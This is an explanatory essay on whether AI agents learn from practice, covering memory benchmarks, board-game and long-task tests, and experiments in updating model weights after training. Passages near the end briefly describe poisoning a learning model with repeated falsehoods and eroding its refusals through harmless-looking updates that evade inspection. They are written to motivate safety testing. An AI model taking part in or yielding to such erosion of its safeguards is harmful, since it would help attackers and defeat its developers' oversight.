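Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call the difference between the two runs the gain:

gain = score with past experience − score without it.

Whatever makes a problem easy or hard for a system affects both scores, so the difference leaves only the effect of the experience.

In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews. The designers gave the tables and columns obscure names, and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share it leaves unused. Suppose an agent needs nine queries on average when it starts afresh each time, so it scores 1 − 9/15, or 0.40. If it can consult its history, which records where the prices are, it needs 6.75 queries on average and scores 0.55, a gain of 0.15.

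Tasks have different scales and systems start from different levels, so Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

If the maximum is 1.00, the agent had 0.60 left to gain and gained 0.15, a quarter of that. A stronger agent that went from 0.80 to 0.85 would also have gained a quarter of what it had left. The measure comes from education, where Richard Hake used it in a 1998 survey of how well different physics courses taught mechanics.

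Normalised gain exaggerates small declines when the starting score is near the maximum, so an agent that fell from 0.95 to 0.93 would have a gain of −40 per cent. It also counts every benefit of having a history, including shallow ones. Min and colleagues found that examples in a prompt can help merely by showing a model what sort of answer to give, and a record of earlier problems could do the same.

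### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues published their benchmark of six tasks and 301 problems in June 2026. Besides querying the database, agents repair a series of faults in one codebase, work out from 90 scans which radio channels are in use, estimate patients' survival from 20 medical studies, forecast furniture sales, and play 120 hands of poker against an opponent with fixed habits.

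The problems in each task share a hidden structure that a model shouldn't know from general training, such as the layout of the software or the poker player's weaknesses. The designers could not just combine questions from existing tests, because a capable model would do well on those from the start. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that what an agent learned early would help it later.

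Experience should matter in the radio task because transmitters alternate between long periods of broadcasting and silence. The current scan misses silent transmitters, but an agent can keep them on its map by remembering earlier scans.

Some tasks also change partway through. After 20 questions, a migration renames the database's tables and reformats its columns, so the agent must discard some of what it has learned. In the radio task, new channels appear at the 31st and 61st scans, but the old ones remain valid, so the agent only has to add to what it has learned.

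The researchers tested five models with several kinds of memory. The simplest kept the whole history in the context. A "notepad" system let the model write and revise its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, and ACE updates a playbook of lessons after each problem. Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, keep one long conversation and use compaction, which replaces older parts with a summary when the context fills up. The table shows the average normalised gain in per cent, with a dash for combinations they didn't test.

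| Form of memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 25.4 | 20.1 | 19.5 | 16.4 | 6.2 |
| Notepad | 18.2 | 7.8 | – | – | 9.4 |
| Claude Code or Codex | 23.9 | 14.6 | – | – | – |
| Mem0 | – | 20.2 | – | – | – |
| ACE | – | 8.6 | – | – | – |

Every system improved with experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, using only its own history, and made about a quarter of the possible gain. ACE, the most expensive system at about $63 a run, gained less than half as much as the same model did with plain context.

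None of the memory systems that Asawa and colleagues tested was clearly better than keeping everything in context. They conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems, but their figures don't support that stronger claim. Mem0 did as well as plain context with GPT-5.4, the notepad did slightly better than plain context with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the margins of error are wide (9.1 points either way for GPT-5.4 with plain context). The finding may not hold for longer jobs, because the test sequences had tens of problems, or 120 at most, and a year of work would not fit in a context window.

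The average also hides large differences between tasks. The leading system learned early in sales forecasting and steadily in the radio task. In the database task, much of its gain came from avoiding the complete failures it often had without a history. It gained very little in the medical, software and poker tasks. On the medical studies, it scored close to zero with or without its history. The experts had judged the pattern across studies learnable, but the systems seemed to follow misleading correlations within individual studies.

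Systems often formed a wrong belief about the database early on and struggled to give it up, even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. In Maria's archive, an agent that decided in the third box that every clerk wrote the month first might go on misdating papers long after a letter dated the 25th of a month had produced an impossible date. Memory can make this worse, because a system without it starts afresh and gets another chance to be right. Asawa and colleagues describe memory systems that hurt performance by preserving outdated beliefs and false generalisations.

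They also separated each system's gain on the first problem after a change, when only older knowledge can help, from its gain on later problems, when the system has had feedback on the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was best at carrying knowledge across a change but adapted less well afterwards. GPT-5.4 with plain context carried almost nothing across, so nearly all its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

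These results are already old. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, none with a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4. The scores had shifted a little. Sonnet 4.6 with plain context and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code tied for the highest gain, at 24.1 per cent. Among the GPT-5.4 systems, Mem0 was now ahead of plain context, by 22.4 per cent to 18.9. Snorkel AI was still working on human scores for some of the tasks. Without those scores, it is hard to judge whether a quarter of the possible improvement is a poor result, since no person may be able to reach the maximum in so few attempts.

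### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI has tested newer models with EBR-bench, which uses Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. According to *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI wanted a game obscure enough that models would not have seen much of it in training, and one that required almost no spatial reasoning, so that poor vision could not explain poor play. The test covers the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced player two to four hours, and has 21 objectives.

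As of 1 July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve with experience when they played a segment of a game 10 or 30 times. They had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and they were told to take notes and that only the last fifth of their games would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below one expert player's 20 objectives. They outscored models from a year earlier, but only because their scores started higher.

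Much of the trouble came from fatigue, the game's form of damage, which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a random player loses 3.5 cards a round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds, which left them too little time for the objectives. They didn't get better at limiting fatigue with practice.

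The models also explored very little. Players build a deck before each game, and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. There are 32 broad types of deck, but each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games, and some never tried another. A model that doesn't vary its play learns little from repetition, however good its memory. When Epoch AI supplied an experienced player's advice, the models achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives, so they could make some use of good notes, although they didn't write such notes themselves.

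Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page describes a July audit by an outside firm, Generality Labs. The auditors praised the game as a test but thought the set-up held the models back. Agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of strategy. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction. Epoch accepted that this help might raise scores but declined to give it, because keeping good notes is part of the ability it wants to measure.

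The test's measure of learning has changed. A run now has eight practice games followed by two that count, and the score is the better of those two. The model also does a comparison run of only two games, both of which count. The learning score, a form of gain, is the score with practice minus the score without it. Both runs use the better of two games, so neither has more chances at a lucky score.

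The second check was a human baseline. From mid-July to mid-August, 15 people with varied experience played through a text interface much like the one the agents used. They earned $30 an hour plus a bonus for good results. Two dropped out, and the best of the other 13 achieved all 21 objectives. Learning is harder to measure in people than in models because people can't forget the game and start again. Epoch compares people's first two games with their last two. People who knew the early games wouldn't count may have tried less hard in them, though the records of their play showed no sign of this.

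In September, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, which lists that researcher's reports. The best human player had used the same card, and earlier models had played it without identifying how powerful it was. Epoch banned the card on 22 September because it let players avoid managing fatigue and travel, which the test was meant to involve. Several other leading models scored about the same without it.

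Astra's perfect scores alone aren't evidence that it learned from practice, because a model that is good enough at reading a rulebook could spot the card before its first game. Only a comparison with the shorter run can distinguish learning from skilled reading.

By that comparison, models had begun to learn. Their learning scores had been negative or indistinguishable from zero at the time of the audit. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two in one experimental setting, and other frontier models gained two to three. Epoch AI also observed that more capable models took better notes.

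Its latest analysis, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Fable 5.2 came out in November, so the earlier finding that AI doesn't get better at this game with practice held for only about four months.

### A day's work on one task

Both of these benchmarks repeat a task or give a series of similar ones. *EdgeBench* (2026) instead gives an agent at least 12 hours on one large task. Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company ByteDance, published it on 7 July. Its 134 tasks range from software engineering and scientific analysis to machine-checked proofs, and experts spent an average of 57 hours on each. The agent can test its work freely and submit a version to a hidden judge for a score or other feedback.

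Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far rose along a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β).

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time the agent takes to reach half the ceiling, and β sets the steepness of the rise. With a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of one hour and β equal to 1, an agent would have 30 points after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and about 55 after twelve. The researchers call this a scaling law of learning from the environment. The curve accounts for 99.8 per cent of the variation in the averages.

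They derive it from a picture of a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes its neighbours easier to reach. If x is the share already achieved, progress depends on both what the agent has to build on and what remains:

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x).

Progress is therefore fastest at the halfway point. Time enters as a logarithm because they assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching an agent must do.

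The close fit is weaker support for this theory than it seems. A best-so-far score can never fall, and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the long plateaus and sudden jumps in individual tasks. Other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for this one. A better test fitted the curve to the first six and a half hours, and the curve then predicted the rest to within one point for all five models. The law is therefore useful for forecasting a benchmark average, but it doesn't predict how one job will go, and the researchers expect it to fail where a task has severe bottlenecks.

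The paper also claims that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which models' first attempts scored similarly low, about 7 points on average, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. That improvement grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Newer models didn't always submit more often, but more of their submissions beat their previous best.

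This trend is striking, but it is based on only 18 tasks and models spanning well under a year. It can't continue for long because the scale ends at 100. Improvement over two hours also reflects existing skill, not just learning. A more skilled programmer with the same poor first draft will fix more of it in that time by applying what they already knew.

One experiment in *EdgeBench* comes closer to testing whether a model improves with experience. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 either worked for 12 hours without a break or made six separate two-hour attempts, with everything erased between attempts and only the best result kept. The continuous run scored 43.0 points, 6.9 more than the separate attempts, which scored 36.1. Having more chances can't explain the difference, because both had the same total time. But the continuous agent also kept its unfinished work, so it could have scored higher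 without getting better at the tasks. To measure that kind of improvement, researchers would have to delete the unfinished work and let the agent keep its notes.

A detailed record of GPT-5.5 trying to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves suggests that agents learn something about a task as they work on it. Only 27 of the model's 224 submissions brought a noticeable improvement, but the feedback changed what it tried next. It found which part of the analysis was lowering its score most and concentrated on that, then kept the parts that worked while it repaired the rest. Its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0.

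### Learning a new game in few moves

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures learning over a much shorter time. It puts a system into small interactive environments, each with several levels, which the system has to figure out by acting in them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the score depends on the number of actions as well as on success because a system that solves a level after thousands of random moves has learned it badly. The number of actions shows how much experience a system needed, while computing cost shows how much reasoning it had to do.

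The scores rose very quickly, but they come from two kinds of set-up. In the standard set-up, every model gets the same plain interface. In an adapted set-up, a developer or researcher adds software suited to a particular model or this kind of task.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | near-perfect |
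| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The March figure is from the ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, which also reported that people could solve all the environments. The September figures are from R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only a score of 99.9 per cent, which fits the adapted result and not the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted ARC Prize's November scores for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and gave Fable 5.2's in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

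Even the lower column shows a large change in eight months. ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra completed levels in fewer actions than the human baseline. A model with fixed weights can therefore work out an unfamiliar environment quickly, which the experiments on in-context learning had shown only for simpler patterns. Some of this ability may come from prior knowledge, both for the model and for the people in the baseline. For example, a model that has read a lot about video games can guess that a key opens a door.

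Keeping what one has learned is harder. In *Continual-ARC*, a benchmark from November 2026, the notes that agents chose to keep saved almost nothing. This fits the complaint about notes in the audit of EBR-bench. An agent may understand its current environment well without knowing which parts of that understanding will be useful later.

### The model or the harness

In all these tests, the model's weights stay fixed, and only the context and the agent's notes and files change. The harness is the software that provides the model's tools, stores its notes and determines when to shorten its history. If an agent improves because its harness supplied a well-chosen note, one might attribute the learning to the harness rather than to the model, which only read the note.

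In the Continual Learning Bench results, the choice of model and the choice of memory system matter about equally. With GPT-5.4, the gain ranged from 7.8 per cent with the notepad to 20.2 per cent with Mem0. With plain context, it ranged from 6.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Model and memory system also interact, since the notepad removed most of GPT-5.4's gain but seemed to help Gemini 3.1 Pro.

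Small technical choices can matter as much as a new model. In August, Epoch AI compared two thresholds for compaction. With the lower one, which made the harness condense the history sooner, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher (nearly three of the 21 objectives), but Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. In EdgeBench, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a context of a million tokens than with 200,000, although it had the same files and notes either way. No single figure can therefore describe how well a model learns unless the harness is specified.

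The note-taking software in EBR-bench is little more than a folder. The model decides what to write there, what to correct and when to look at it, and scores rose as better models made these decisions. Storing notes in the harness therefore doesn't show that the harness does the learning. An explorer who keeps the details of a coastline in a logbook has still learned the coastline. The case is different when a person has built knowledge of the task into the harness. An agent that improves by following an expert's strategy guide has learned from the guide, and a harness tuned to one benchmark may contain much of its author's experience.

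A reasonable rule is to count a harness only if it would work equally well on a task its developers had never seen. A folder for notes meets that standard. For the same reason, the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3 is a safer guide than the adapted software, at least until that software is tested on other problems. Burnell and colleagues, who recommend testing whole systems, would count results from both, which is sensible for someone who only wants the archive catalogued. But the claim at issue is about what language models can do, so it is best tested with as little outside help as possible.

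Learning by notes also differs from human learning. Erasing the notes removes what the agent learned from them, and copying them to many other agents gives them all the same experience at once, including any mistakes. Because the agent has to reread its notes each time, it can keep only what it can put into words and fit into its context. Much of what an experienced worker knows may be hard to write down.

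### From games to jobs

Epoch AI chose a game because it thinks working something out from scratch involves the same core activity in a game, a new job or a scientific problem. If so, the results matter outside games, because an agent that starts out poor at a job could become good at it. Tests before release would also be a less reliable guide to what a model might later do, including anything dangerous.

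Games make learning unusually easy, though. Earthborne Rangers restarts the same five days each time, the rules don't change, and the player can find out within hours what worked. Maria might not discover a mistake in the catalogue until a historian looked for a missing deed two years later. An office also can't be reset for another try. Games can also reward a single clever trick, which is why Epoch had to ban a card.

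Continual Learning Bench, which includes software faults and sales forecasts, is closer to paid work, and the older models learned unevenly on it. It isn't clear whether newer models have the same limits. Results on EBR-bench went from no learning to substantial learning within months. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including Fable 5.2, which had improved so much at the board game, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

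Hong's study didn't measure learning, so it can't show whether these models fell short because they hadn't had time to learn the job or for some other reason. A new employee might also fall short in the first week. The published tests last for hours or days, but distinguishing these explanations would require keeping the same agent in the same job for months and comparing it with a copy that forgets everything each evening.

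## Experiments in updating the weights after training

The agents in those tests kept their experience in notes and files. Developers could instead train the model itself on each conversation or each day's work, so that it wouldn't need the notes. Fine-tuning works on any text, so a developer could run a few training steps on Maria's correction, but there are several reasons not to.

Updating a network's weights after training can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the network already knows. It can also cause loss of plasticity, which Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* by training networks much smaller than language models on long series of tasks. The networks gradually got worse at learning anything new, until they learned no better than very shallow ones.

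Users are also unreliable, as the prankster's 1319 showed, and a saboteur could send the same falsehood thousands of times. If Maria mentioned an illness, a shared model might reveal it to a stranger, and the company couldn't simply delete it as it can delete a note. Newly learned answers also become much more probable even in unrelated contexts, according to evidence cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025).

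Giving each user a separate model would contain these problems, but it would be expensive. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so copies for a million users would need 16 million gigabytes. Adapters need much less storage because they leave the original weights unchanged and add a small set of new ones. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter might have 131,072 weights, less than 1 per cent of the original 16.8 million. But the company would still have to pay for each user's training.

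### How learning one fact damages another

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 on questions and answers, and varied how many of the facts were new to it. The model learned new facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about facts it already knew. As it learned them, it also gave more wrong answers to other questions. A simple formula described the results well:

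accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share known and learned) − 8.3 × (share new and learned).

After fully learning a training set of familiar facts, the model would score about 44 per cent on other questions. If half the facts were new, it would score about 36 per cent. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, but by then the model had learned only a few of the new facts.

One explanation for why fine-tuning on new facts makes models hallucinate was that it teaches them to guess, by rewarding answers they have no basis for. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found a better explanation, which is that learning new facts makes a model worse at recalling facts it already knew. They trained the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 familiar facts and 8,000 new ones. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training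 peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new ones. Training on familiar facts alone caused no such fall. Models with 7 and 8 billion weights showed the same pattern.

The researchers then invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, but learning identifiers never lowered it by more than 4 points. If the cause were a habit of guessing or a lack of space, the names and the identifiers should have done similar damage.

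Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with a memory of keys and values, much like the one Geva and colleagues found in feed-forward layers. Each place has a key, and the memory uses it to give every country a score. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score for Bergadena, but it also changes the score for Milan:

change for Milan = change for Bergadena × overlap between their keys.

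Suppose Milan scores 2.0 for Italy and 0.5 for Greece, its key overlaps Bergadena's by 0.8, and training raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 2.0. Greece's score for Milan then rises by 1.6, from 0.5 to 2.1, and the model places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, the score would rise only to 0.7 and Milan would stay in Italy. This example ignores that training also lowers the scores of other countries. In a test with 10,000 places and four kinds of name, forgetting rose from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names' keys became more like those of real cities. Training a model on the date of Maria's bridge should therefore most harm its recall of the dates of similar bridges.

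Self-distillation prevented most of this damage. The researchers froze a copy of the model early in training, then penalised the model whenever its probabilities moved away from the copy's. Accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Penalising changes to the weights themselves worked much less well, because that penalty applies whether or not a change affects the answers.

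### The same facts in training and in the context

Even when fine-tuning does no harm, a model may learn less from it than from the same text placed in its context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information each way.

One test used the fictional celebrities from the original study of the reversal curse, with 3,600 training examples. The model was given each fact with the name before the description, then had to match a description to one of four names. It was almost always right when the examples were in its context, but after fine-tuning its accuracy was near zero, where guessing would give 25 per cent. This was because it tended to choose names that had come after descriptions in its training data.

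A harder test used 110 categories of animals and objects with real-world relations but nonsense names. If "gruds" are "abmes" and "abmes" are "rony", the model should infer that gruds are rony, just as dogs are warm-blooded because they are mammals. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,200 short documents, but put only an eighth of them in the context because longer contexts caused interference. The model still did better on reversals and two-step inferences with documents in context than after fine-tuning. The difference was smaller than with the celebrities because the fine-tuned model could sometimes use related facts to reach the answer another way. Neither method did well on categories about which the model had learned only one fact.

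The study tested only one model, so the size of the gap may differ in others. The researchers also found a way to close much of the gap. They had a model read the facts in its context and write out what followed from them, including reversals, and then added these statements to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set often gave better results than providing the facts in context. Much of the weakness of fine-tuning therefore comes from implications that the original sentences leave unstated.

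### Models that write their own training data

In June 2025, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to do this rewriting itself (*Self-Adapting Language Models*). Their method, SEAL, prompts the model to list several implications of a passage. From Maria's correction, the model might write "The stone bridge was already open in 1914". SEAL then fine-tunes an adapter on this text, called a self-edit, and tests the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. It repeats this for several self-edits, then trains the model to write more self-edits like the one that led to the best score.

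Researchers tested SEAL on Qwen2.5-7B with passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage in the prompt.

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before SEAL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
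| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and implications after SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the bare passage taught the model almost nothing, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models need to see a fact in several wordings. After two rounds of SEAL, the 7-billion-weight model wrote slightly better study material for itself than the much stronger GPT-4.1. It still got more than half the questions wrong, although it understood the passages well when they were in its context.

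SEAL is also slow. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so testing five for each of 50 passages would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another. When the researchers applied a series of self-edits to the same model, its scores on earlier passages gradually declined, though they didn't collapse. Training also requires questions with known answers, which check only whether the model has learned the passage. If the passage wrongly gave 1319 as the bridge's date, SEAL would reward the model for learning it.

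### Training for a single question

A second experiment with SEAL used test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on a problem before solving it. The problems were ARC puzzles, which give a few examples of a rule for transforming a grid and ask for the result on a new grid. A method by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues rotates and flips the example grids to make more examples, trains an adapter on the enlarged set, and then has the model solve the puzzle.

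Zweiger and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B, a model with a billion weights, to choose the settings for this training, such as which rotations to use and how long to train. It solved the test puzzles in 72.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent before it learned to choose the settings and none when it only had the examples in its prompt. However, the researchers used only eight test puzzles, which they had picked because such a model could solve them with the best settings.

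Test-time training changes a model's weights, but the learning lasts only if the software keeps the changes. Usually the software discards them before the next puzzle, so Behrouz and colleagues classify test-time training as a form of in-context learning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey published in August, also uses persistence as the criterion for lasting learning, but describes newer methods that can meet it. One of these, TTT-E2E, trains parts of the model to predict the next token of a long text as the model processes it. Another, TTRL, derives rewards from the model's own answers to questions without known solutions. Keeping these updates would make them useful for later questions, but would also bring back the risk of forgetting.

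### Layers that change at different speeds

Hope, the model that Behrouz and colleagues proposed in December 2025 as an application of Nested Learning, changes the network's design to reduce this danger. In place of a transformer block's single fixed perceptron, Hope has a chain of perceptrons that keep learning on different schedules. For each token, the software calculates a correction g to a perceptron's weights θ. It adds up the corrections over C tokens and then applies them all at once:

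θ_new = θ_old − η × (sum of g over the last C tokens),

where η sets the size of the step. If C is 1,000 for one perceptron and 10,000 for the next, the fast one changes ten times before the slow one changes once.

The fast perceptron can quickly learn something new, such as Maria's correction. When later text overwrites the correction there, a slower perceptron may still store it, and training can transfer it back to the fast one. Updating also takes little computation because only a few perceptrons change at any moment. Another part of Hope generates its own training targets, so the model partly learns how to modify itself.

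But the schedules sometimes coincide. In this example, both perceptrons change at every 10,000th token, when both can lose old knowledge. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Language Models Need Sleep* by adding a phase in which the model takes in nothing new and consolidates what it recently learned.

Before a fast layer changes, the software adds a small set of new weights to the next slower layer. It trains only these weights until the model with the planned change behaves as it did before the change. The new weights thus store what the fast layer is about to lose, and the slower layer's older weights stay as they were. The next stage, called dreaming, builds on SEAL. The model writes practice material for itself, and the software rewards it for material that improves its performance.

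On the same SQuAD test, the full method scored 48.9 per cent for single passages, compared with 46.7 for SEAL. For 200 passages, the scores were 46.2 and 43.2 per cent. Without dreaming, the full method's single-passage score fell to 35.7 per cent, so most of the benefit came from the practice material and relatively little from consolidation.

Consolidation mattered more when the model had to learn one thing after another. In one test, it learned to translate from Manchu and then from Kalamang, two languages new to it. Its performance dropped sharply when it had to handle both using ordinary in-context learning, but with three stages of consolidation it translated almost as well as when it learned each language separately. In text-classification tests using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, Hope also did better with consolidation than without it.

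These experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion weights, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Each sleep also adds weights, or activates some that the designers held in reserve, so a model that learned for years would need to keep growing or start with a large reserve.

No deployed chatbot is known to use SEAL, test-time training, Hope or the sleep framework. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which presented the method to a wider audience in October 2026, still described language models as "largely static" once deployed. The closest equivalent in a product is Cursor's frequent retraining on pooled feedback.

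### When the world changes too

A model should not always preserve old knowledge. If the town replaces its stone bridge, the chatbot should stop saying that the old bridge is open but still remember when that bridge was built. For this reason, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a July paper from the University of California, Berkeley, redefines continual learning as becoming more competent while the world changes. It compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B, including some that change the weights and others that only rewrite the prompt.

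In one test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then to answer questions about biology. Another test used both facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and facts that stayed the same. In a third, the model trained on company filings one year at a time and predicted whether each company's share price would rise in the next 30 days. The table shows how four of the methods performed.

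| Method | New subjects | Changed facts | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, which rewrites the prompt | Learned finance quickly, then lost nearly all of it | Learned the most changes, but got worse on unchanged facts | Got worse on later years |
| SDFT, a form of self-distillation | Ended at or above its starting score on all three | Got much worse on unchanged facts | Did better on later years |
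| GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning | Ended below its starting score on at least one | Learned changes while largely keeping other facts | Got worse on past and later years |
| In-place test-time training | Little improvement | Little change | Little change |

GRPO did well when the reward clearly identified the right answer and badly when the outcome was mostly noise, as with share prices. That weakness matters for learning from users, whose reactions are also noisy. In-place test-time training resets the weights after each input, so nothing accumulated from one input to the next.

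SDFT's score on unchanged facts, where 1 is perfect, fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, in which self-distillation succeeded. One possible reason is that Kaplan's group always compared the model with the same early copy, whereas the Berkeley researchers replaced the copy after every stage, so errors could build up. The Berkeley researchers' model also had to replace old facts, not just add new ones.

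SDFT's accuracy on later years' share prices rose from roughly 50 per cent before training to about 62 per cent. Part of the increase may have come from the test itself, since fewer later years remained to test on after each stage.

In a fourth test, agents carried out a series of steps that depended on earlier ones in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Both kinds of learning helped. A playbook of written advice raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step tasks from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Qwen3-8B failed all the three-step tasks at first, but completed 40 per cent after fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts. Its success rate fell to 6.7 per cent on ten-step tasks.

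The researchers conclude that rewriting prompts is not enough in most of these situations and that models need to learn by updating their weights. This conclusion is fair for the model they tested, which answered without reasoning first. It may be less true of the newest models, since Claude Fable 5.2 and others have learned a board game from their own notes.

### Is forgetting curable?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode with his former student and co-founder of the company Oak Lab, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He thinks the cure lies in the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which he, Dohare and colleagues developed to counter loss of plasticity. This method keeps resetting a small share of a network's least-used units so that some are always available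 for new learning.

Continual backpropagation should help a network keep learning, but it is less clear that it would stop a model from wrongly placing Milan in Greece. Kaplan and colleagues found that forgetting came from overlap between similar facts, not from a lack of room for new ones. Fresh units would help only if the new facts used them instead of the old keys. None of the language-model experiments described here tested continual backpropagation.

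These experiments give some support to the idea that forgetting can be prevented. Self-distillation prevented most of the loss in one round of training, and sleep nearly prevented it across two languages. But these were short sequences in models with at most 8 billion weights, and SDFT protected skills in one test but damaged knowledge of facts in another. A chatbot would have to keep what it had learned through millions of updates from people who disagree with each other.

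### Testing a model that keeps learning

Developers now test a model before release assuming its weights won't change. If those tests show that the model can't help someone attack a power grid, the result applies to every copy, although better software or notes may still extend what it can do. If the weights kept changing, the result would apply only to the model as released. A copy that spent six months with a security team might acquire abilities the released version lacked.

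Updates could also weaken safeguards, because a model learns to refuse dangerous requests through training, and that behaviour depends on its weights too. The experiments on forgetting measured facts and skills, so they don't show how easily refusals would disappear, but they do show that training on one thing can unintentionally damage another. An attacker might also train a model to comply with dangerous requests through a series of updates that each looked harmless.

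An inspector can read a model's notes, delete them or test the model without them, but can't read a change spread across millions of weights in the same way. One harmful update to shared weights would reach every user. Giving each user separate weights might instead leave the developer with millions of different models, most of them untested.

Developers could test the learning process as well as the model. Before release, they could let copies learn from demanding work and from deliberate attacks, then measure what each copy could do. After release, they could hold back updates until the changed model passed a fixed set of tests, and keep earlier versions to undo a bad change. Cursor already tests each new version of Composer before releasing it, which is practical for one shared model every five hours. A full safety evaluation after every conversation would be impractical, so the speed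 of safe learning might depend on how quickly developers could test what a model had learned.

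## Expert judgements on whether this counts towards general intelligence

People who accept the same experimental results can still disagree about whether a chatbot has any general intelligence. Some judge it by the range of things it can do. Others care most about whether it gets better at them, so they think a model that doesn't change after release lacks the most important part of general intelligence.

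### The case that it has already arrived

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft made the best-known early claim that a large language model had a form of general intelligence, in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (March 2023). They based this claim on GPT-4's ability to reason and create, and on the range of its abilities, from medicine to coding. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck described the moment that convinced him. He had asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in mathematical documents. He was confident that no such drawing existed online, but the model produced a recognisable, if imperfect, unicorn.

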